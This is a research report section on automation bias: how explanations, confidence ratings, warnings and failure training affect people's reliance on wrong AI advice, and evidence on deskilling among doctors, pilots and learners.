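The doctors took 10 to 11 minutes per case, but people have no time to write down a judgement first when an emergency allows only seconds. In some jobs, they start forming one before the advice arrives anyway. A dispatcher, for example, is already questioning the caller when a cardiac arrest alert appears. Delaying the alert so that the dispatcher can form an opinion first would make little sense, because the Copenhagen program was only about 20 seconds ahead of the dispatchers and the delay would use up that time.

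### Reasons and ratings

If people follow wrong advice because they cannot tell it from right advice, explaining the advice might help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from patients' records and chest X-rays. Some of the AI's predictions came from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. The explanations were coloured patches on the X-ray marking the areas that had influenced the prediction, so they could have alerted clinicians when the biased model relied on something irrelevant.

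| | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with full recovery of the loss.

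Explanations may fail to help for several reasons. A coloured patch shows where the model found its evidence but not why that evidence matters, and a clinician who does not know that models can be biased in this way may find the patch reassuring. Explanations may also not attract more attention when they are most needed. The intensive-care doctors at Imperial College spent no more time looking at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. People may also look at an explanation without taking it in, like the students with the life-support system.

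Explanations of a different kind have worked better in industrial control. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, studied displays that show what automation is doing. The displays had the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual plant components, but not when it carried out whole procedures. Following a machine through a long procedure takes an operator more effort than seeing that it is opening a valve, and it is harder to decide what the display should show.

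A rating asks less of people than an explanation does. They don't have to judge the aid's reasoning, only to notice that this piece of advice is less dependable than usual. For this purpose, the rating must vary from case to case. Suppose that an aid is right in 90% of cases overall. It shows a green light in 80% of cases and is right in 98% of those, and a red light in the other 20%, where it is right in 58%. A professional who is right in 75% of cases of either colour could then follow the aid on green and rely on their own judgement on red:

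0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.75 ≈ 93%

This beats both following the aid every time (90%) and ignoring it (75%). A professional who knew only the aid's overall accuracy could do no better than always follow it. But the benefit depends on the professional being more accurate than the aid in the red cases. If those cases are hard for everyone, and the professional gets only half of them right, following the aid is still better.

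*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of two additions to AI advice. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group of doctors also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of assessments by three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

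This result is better than the one from Jabbour's explanations. The doctors in the comparison group also had training in AI, so the display seems to have helped beyond what training did. The treated doctors received both the reminder and the ratings, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The ratings are the more likely cause, because a single figure for overall accuracy does not help anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

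The method may work less well in practice, for two reasons. Half of the recommendations contained errors, so there were far more errors to catch than there would be with an aid that is nearly always right. The researchers had also planted those errors. Other AI models may easily detect a planted error but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, especially about diseases that are rare in the material they were all trained on. The doctor would then see a green light for wrong advice.

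Confidence ratings are the only addition to advice that has helped people who had to act quickly. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published a follow-up to the icing experiment with 30 instructor pilots. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a display of its confidence that changed as they flew. The pilots with the display stalled significantly less often. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which suggests the display kept them open to the possibility that the aid was wrong.

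A pilot can take in a colour or a level at a glance, so a rating can be useful even when there are only seconds to act, provided the pilot has already learned what to do at each level. Making the rating accurate is harder, because designers check it against outcomes, for instance by counting how often the aid was right when its light was green, and a rare event gives them few outcomes to count. A green light may then mean only that the aid does well on common cases, and the pilot cannot tell whether it is also reliable in the rare one.

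## Does training against the aid's errors work?

An organisation often cannot change the display of an aid it has bought, but it can train the people who use it. In their 2010 review, however, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

This training can mean telling people that the aid may be wrong, letting them see it fail, or teaching them how such systems work and how to question their output. The results differ too much to say whether training in general works.

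### Seeing the aid fail

Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin compared the effect of a warning alone with that of a warning plus direct experience of an aid's failures. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to run a life-support simulation, an earlier version of the one the laboratory used to compare degrees of automation. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults for the other half. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter went through the results with them after each 20-minute session so that nobody could overlook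 the failures.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also looked at the instruments more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

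The groups were small (18% is two students out of eleven), but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The gap disappeared when the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, which 18% of one group and 22% of the other overlooked. The first failure during the work had apparently taught the warned students what the others had already learned in training. A professional who sees the aid fail only once in a career would learn this too late to use it.

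On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause. This time 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did equally badly. Seeing the aid miss faults had not made students more careful about its diagnoses.

An earlier experiment in the same laboratory used wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues recount that students who had met wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told about them. But they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, so the training protected them only against the kind of failure they had practised.

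The students in the 2008 experiment had seen the alarm fail but never a wrong diagnosis, so they doubted only the alarm, which is a reasonable response to the evidence. Bahner and colleagues call this desirable because it is the functional specificity that Lee and See wanted. It may not always occur, since in an older experiment by Muir and Moray distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

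Practice with one kind of error can't be relied on to help with another, so trainers have to prepare exercises for each. Suppose an aid both detects cardiac arrests and coaches the caller through CPR. Dispatchers would need some exercises in which it misses an arrest and others in which it gives a wrong instruction. Trainers also have to know how the aid fails. An organisation that collects reports of failures from all its staff can build exercises from them, but it can't rehearse a failure that nobody has yet seen.

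Failure training is also only one influence on these errors. Manzey and colleagues note that the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75% across two of the laboratory's experiments, and each figure includes students with and without failure training. How thoroughly students had checked the aid on earlier faults helped predict who would follow the wrong diagnosis. In the 2008 experiment, students who rejected it had looked at 89% of the readings needed to check the aid on those earlier faults, compared with 49% for students who followed it.

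### Does the lesson last?

The Berlin laboratory later tested what happens when an aid fails early and then works well for a long time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one.

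| Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students whose aid had not failed earlier followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those whose aid had. The difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the short runs. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted.

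The students' checking gives more reason for optimism. In the long sessions, those who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap did not narrow over the two hours. They did not take detectably longer to decide. Their stated trust fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they went on checking as before. A manager can therefore better judge whether such training is still working by watching what people check, since asking them how much they trust the aid could mislead.

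Reichenbach and colleagues expected students to become more careless as the run of correct diagnoses grew longer, but the students did not. This weighs against the idea that each success rewards people for skipping a check, although 20 successes are few compared with what a professional sees in a year. The students may also have been unusually careful, because only those who had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid could take part.

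Two hours is a short time, and in both experiments students encountered the early and later failures on the same day. A police officer or an intensive-care doctor might go years, and see thousands of correct outputs, between a training exercise and the aid's next serious error. Hospital staff lose much of their skill at CPR within months, and nobody has shown that a habit of checking the aid lasts longer.

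### What is a warning worth by itself?

All the Berlin students had been told the aid could fail, so the experiments show what experience adds to a warning but not what a warning does alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings directly with students and online volunteers.

The volunteers played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. An AI system labelled each of 60 samples positive or negative. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Volunteers who worked without AI misjudged only 4% of these samples.

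| Warning | Wrong with the warning | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
| The same general warning, repeated in a new experiment | 32% | 35% |

(The figures are for the samples on which the AI was wrong, while it was switched on.)

In the first two experiments, a one-sentence warning on the screen seemed to reduce errors with very little effort. The third experiment used the same task and the same general warning as the second, but the warning made no significant difference. When the second and third experiments are pooled, the error rate is roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning most plausibly has a modest benefit. Even people who had the warning did far worse than those who had no AI.

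The wording of the error rate may matter too. Some volunteers in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as "20% wrong". They misjudged 20% of the critical samples, a rate between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either. A supplier that advertises an aid's accuracy can't assume it has also warned people about the errors.

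Many volunteers followed the AI although they knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used it said they had noticed errors. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, whether or not they had read the warning. Skitka's students likewise thought their aid less reliable than it was and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A general warning that an aid can be wrong therefore gives many people information they already have. They need to know which recommendation is wrong, and a general warning does not identify it.

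Vicente and Matute also found that volunteers kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. Volunteers who had used the AI without a warning then misjudged 24% of the critical samples, while those who had been warned misjudged 15% and those who had never had AI misjudged 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

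In the first experiment, the warning did not make people perform worse on samples where the AI was right. This is only partly reassuring, because the task was so easy that people could ignore correct advice and still get the answer. A doctor who becomes wary of an aid that detects more than she does may perform worse as a result.

### Instructions, prompts and a second pair of eyes

Safety rules often require the operator to verify the machine's output. Skitka's follow-up experiment with 144 students tested whether such a rule changes anything. She used the same desktop flights and the same two kinds of failure as before, with six failures of each kind. She told some students that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they had to. She told a third group that they had to check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors, why people make them and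 how to avoid them. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the aid's errors significantly reduced their own. They followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than students with ordinary training, though they still followed more than two in five of them. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt on the screen significantly reduced errors.

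No form of training made a significant difference to omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka offers no explanation, but the two kinds of error take different efforts to avoid. Someone who has learned to be suspicious of the aid can check the gauge when an instruction arrives. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts them to look, so they have to keep scanning on their own while tracking the target. The Berlin students who had experienced missed alarms did keep scanning, so the habit can be taught, though apparently not by explanation alone.

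The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared with both right and wrong instructions, and so gave no indication of which were wrong. By contrast, the traffic-light ratings that helped doctors judge ChatGPT's advice varied from one recommendation to the next.

The students made just as many errors in pairs as alone. In a companion experiment, published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional airline crews in a flight simulator. Automation bias persisted even though pilots train to cross-check each other, and neither training about the bias nor a prompt to verify had a measurable effect. Skitka notes that no pilots flew the simulation alone for comparison, so the experiment could not directly measure what the second pilot contributed.

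An explanation that helped students did nothing for professionals. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the earlier experiment already knew that a fire message needed confirming, and people who know a rule but fail to apply it under a heavy workload are unlikely to gain much from hearing it again. Crew members also share displays, so if both pilots read the same false message first, the second opinion is not independent of the first.

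### Twenty hours of AI literacy

Hospitals and medical schools have begun to teach doctors how language models work, hoping that doctors will use the models critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

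Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

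Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases in the group given errors.

These averages understate the gap in the three cases with errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in the cases with errors would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably greater.

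Every doctor in the trial had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show whether the training works, though it is sometimes taken as proof that it doesn't. These doctors lost 14 points, but untrained doctors might have lost the same or more, say 25. The result does show that 20 hours of teaching was not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

There was also no group without AI, so the 14-point gap is hard to interpret. One group had good advice on six cases and the other on three, so part of the gap may reflect help the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI scored seven to ten points higher than doctors with conventional resources alone. The cases and scoring were different, but a gap of that size can evidently arise without anyone being misled.

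Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor who receives a misleading laboratory result or a confident but mistaken opinion from a colleague will also diagnose less accurately, and nobody would call that automation bias. Their objection has support from the experiment in which identical wrong advice did similar damage whether doctors attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. To show a bias specific to machines, the Qazi trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from another source.

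If the objection is right and people mishandle advice from any source, a course on how language models work addresses the wrong problem. Doctors would gain more from practice in testing a diagnosis against the evidence, whoever proposed it. The errors would still be just as dangerous to patients, and an AI system may produce wrong advice more fluently, and for far more doctors at once, than any single colleague could.

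Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose four zones to guide when a doctor should defer to AI and when to scrutinise it. Such a scheme is more specific than an instruction to "be critical", which applies equally to all advice and so doesn't help doctors decide where to focus their limited attention. It is likely to work least well in rare cases, because sorting a case correctly requires knowing how well the AI does on similar cases, and few people know this about a disease or an emergency that hardly ever occurs.

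A teaching exercise with 185 second-year medical students shows how hard it is to tell an aid's good advice from its bad advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave the students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose on average, most of all among students whose first rankings were poor. It improved for 65 students and got worse for 26.

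Students in both of these groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy had not changed. Hayden and colleagues infer that the students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. That goes slightly beyond the data, since students may report being influenced without claiming that the influence was helpful. Still, 26 students switched from a better answer to a worse one just after hearing about the limitations of AI. As in the Pakistani trial, everyone received the teaching, so its effect remains unknown.

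### Can training prevent automation bias?

Training can reduce omission errors, but no form of it has eliminated either omission or commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's claim is therefore literally true, though people often wrongly repeat it as if training made no difference. Manzey can hardly have meant that, since he had co-written the paper on the 2008 experiments, in which seeing the aid fail cut omission errors from 80% to 18%.

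However, the evidence for failure training has large gaps. It comes from studies of a few dozen engineering students each, all in one laboratory and using one simulated task. The only professionals in these studies were airline crews, who did not benefit from an explanation, and doctors, who had no untrained group to compare with. Testing failure training on working dispatchers or pilots, with the aid's next error coming months after the training, would be more useful than another experiment on warnings.

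Such a test should also count how often people reject good advice. Bahner and colleagues and Reichenbach and colleagues counted missed faults and cases where people followed a wrong diagnosis, but not cases where they rejected a right one. When an aid is very reliable, rejecting its good advice even slightly more often can cancel the benefit of training. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and training reduces the share of wrong advice people follow from 20% to 5%. That prevents 1.5 errors. If the training also leads people to reject right advice and so make a mistake in 0.15% of the other 990 cases, it causes about as many errors as it prevents.

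How a course presents the aid's failures could therefore matter as much as whether it includes them. In the Berlin training, the aid missed two faults in ten, and trainees who take that as the normal rate will distrust an aid that misses one in 1,000. It seems safer to teach people to check the aid's advice than to teach them to distrust it, because someone who checks correct advice against good evidence will usually accept it. This works only where people have evidence to check and time to check it.

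A pilot has about five seconds to begin responding to a collision-avoidance advisory. That is too short for a useful check, so training pilots to second-guess advisories would do harm. But pilots also have to keep looking for other aircraft while the system is silent, since it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Failure training may be useful here because its effects are narrow. The Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms watched their instruments more closely and were no more inclined than the others to reject the aid's advice. If pilots respond in the same way, simulator sessions in which the system misses an aircraft could make them more watchful without slowing their response to advisories.

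## Does working with an aid weaken the skill to do without it?

A professional who catches an aid's mistake still has to do the task without the aid. Someone who learned the job before the aid arrived may have lost the skill to do so (deskilling). A newcomer who trained with the aid may never have acquired that skill, which some medical educators call never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, suggests that never-skilling is harder to notice, because a test for declining skill won't identify someone who never had the skill.

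### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

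In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The program then ran on some days and not on others as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

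Before they had the AI program, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Randomisation determined only which days had AI, so it cannot rule out other changes between the two periods. One such change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either the doctors' skill declined by more than the AI made up for, or the patients were different. Budzyń and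 colleagues favour the first explanation.

Chance may also have played a part. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if some centres had been lucky beforehand. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

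*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection: the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because they were so uncommon that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half, and because a doctor who becomes less watchful would probably overlook small growths first.

### Did the result hold up elsewhere?

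In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
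| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss remains possible. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, where lapses in attention might show most.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different result. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors work without AI for a while.

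A Japanese study fits that explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years while half of its endoscopy rooms had AI. Detection rates did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the system.

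These results make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, but they provide little evidence about rare events. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. If the program did harm them, it more likely changed their habits. For instance, they may have started waiting for a mark on the screen instead of searching. The best evidence on skills that people hardly ever use comes from pilots.

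### What airline pilots could still do

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The experimenters took away different automated systems to see what the pilots could do without them.

The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. On arrivals without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer, they went off one of 48 assigned courses and strayed more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes. On autopilot, they strayed that far from one of 48 altitudes, but the difference was not significant. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying without these aids.

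The pilots did much worse without the computer that handles navigation. All but one could tune in a radio beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven were wrong about where they had to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors. All had trained in this kind of navigation, but none still practised it.

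The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments go wrong.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

Even the airspeed fault, which nearly everyone diagnosed, brought 15 pilots close enough to a stall to trigger the warning. Half of them triggered it at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

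These pilots may have lost some of the thinking skills and never properly learned others. Casner told Inside Science, in *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), that pilots don't really learn how to plan an investigation of a fault. The experiment had no earlier tests of the same pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots lost through automation. Surprise may also explain part of their trouble with the instruments.

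Still, the pattern matches an experiment from 1971, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of a flight. (Hospital staff lose the physical skill of CPR quickly, but Casner and colleagues say that hand-eye skills last only if people learned them well in the first place.)

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills by following what the automation is doing. The correlation fits that idea, but pilots who are easily distracted might do worse under any conditions.

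### Learning beside an aid

According to *AI as Teammate*, there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in medical trainees, which means failing to develop a skill because they trained with AI. The most encouraging study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer looking, perhaps because frequent alerts during training had taught them to search carefully.

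The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one unusually good or careless doctor could account for much of the difference. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training. The less experienced Norwegians, who had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, found more polyps while the program was on but showed no clear lasting gain.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 79 students to spend an hour learning to judge tooth decay on X-rays, either with or without an AI program that marked the decay in colour. A day later, without AI, the two groups scored 27.7 and 27.4 out of 60, so training with AI had done no measurable harm. But neither group scored better than before the lesson, which makes the study a poor test of whether an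 aid interferes with learning.

The losses come mainly from tasks where AI can supply the whole answer. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it. Once it was gone, they did significantly worse than people who had worked without it and were more likely to give up. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding bugs, especially if they had used the AI passively.

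How much learners still think for themselves may matter more than whether they have an aid. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse after it was removed. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked. This does not prove that reasoning protects skill, because people who find puzzles hard may both ask for more help and reason less. But if it does, that would explain why a box on a colonoscopy screen, which leaves the doctor to inspect the spot and decide, seems to do less harm than a finished answer.

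### When the recommendations stop

Advice can also leave people worse off within minutes. In an article for Wharton's business magazine, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players, including 36 titled masters, from 55 countries. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

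Players who saw the best move played better on that move, but on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who saw only the flag gained less at first but also played better on the moves that followed. Over the whole game, players with either kind of help did better than players with none.

Poulidis and colleagues think that telling players which move to make reduced their effort and left them unprepared for what came next. The resulting position may also have contributed, since a player who makes a move they would not have found can end up in a position they don't understand. Either way, this is a lapse during a game, and nobody has shown that the players became weaker at chess.

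The same could happen in an emergency. Someone who follows a recommendation to give a drug or shut down an engine must then deal with the consequences, perhaps without further advice, and may not know why the action was right. A flag that only draws attention to the situation avoids some of this problem, but using it takes time and knowledge. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the flag alone, and weaker players got less.

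### Why rarity makes it worse

If people use a skill only when the aid fails, they practise it less as the aid improves. Suppose a doctor sees 200 cases of some illness a year. Without an aid, she diagnoses them all herself. If she leaves the diagnosis to an aid that fails in 1% of cases, she diagnoses two a year herself. If the aid fails in 0.1% of cases, she diagnoses one every five years. A professional who meets an emergency every two years, with an aid that fails 1% of the time, would need the unaided skill once in 200 years.

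People have little or no practice at rare emergencies for an aid to take away, so they may lose more skill when it handles ordinary cases. Klein's fire lieutenant sensed danger because he knew normal kitchen fires so well. A commander who had relied on an aid to read those fires might not have noticed the danger.

Losing a skill does not always make the work more dangerous. Suppose an aid fails in ten of every 1,000 cases and its users can rescue eight of them, so two end badly. A better aid that fails in only one case per 1,000 would do less harm, even if its users could rescue none. But if users lose their skill while the aid stays the same, bad outcomes rise from two to ten.

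In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They say this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. That is sensible, but for rare events an organisation may have no good estimate of how often the tool will be wrong, and so of how much skill it can safely lose.

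### Which remedies have anyone tested?

Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and recording separately how well doctors do with and without it. Some airlines already encourage pilots to switch off automation from time to time. Scheduled unaided work is a natural remedy, but no study in this report has compared people who had it with people who did not.

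The colonoscopy studies offer an indirect test. The Polish doctors had days without AI throughout, so if AI caused their decline, those days were not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and they maintained their detection rate. Three of the Polish study's authors, replying to van de Sande and other critics, said the study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

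Switching off a useful aid also puts the people who need help that day at greater risk. Simulation avoids that risk, but the exercises have to vary. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the faults no better than the other pilots, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

Another proposal is to have people judge each case before they see the advice. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that trainees who always start from an AI's list of possible diagnoses never practise making one. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung scans, likewise favours reading the scan first to preserve skill, but it measured accuracy and reading time, not whether skill lasted. Reading first and then reviewing the AI's marks added about 78 seconds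 per scan on average, but the increase was not statistically significant. For emergencies, people would have to practise judging first in training or when they review a case afterwards.

Teaching may help newcomers more than rules about when to look at the aid. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a randomised trial with 45 first-year residents. The most successful group used the chatbot and met a senior doctor for an hour a week to correct the chatbot's answers. All the groups studied for the same total time.

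Casner's results suggest that experienced pilots should spend most of their limited practice time on navigation and diagnosing faults, since their hand flying has held up better. This advice assumes that pilots learned to fly by hand well enough to retain the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to future pilots if basic training puts less emphasis on hand flying.

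## What happens when police and soldiers act on automated alerts?

Police officers and soldiers often receive automated alerts second-hand, from a colleague, a dispatcher or a database, while pilots and doctors usually see an aid's advice themselves and can compare it with a gauge or a patient. An officer or soldier may not know how doubtful the original alert was, or that somebody has already rejected it. Someone else could therefore often have stopped the mistake more easily than the person who drew the gun or fired the missile.

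### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding a packet of crisps while he waited for a lift with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns, and it flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the timeline. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* adds the dispatch time from a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026.

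| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends out the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review it and cancel it |
| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 | The police send officers |
| 7.23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the lawsuit, many of the officers had their guns out. They made the four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

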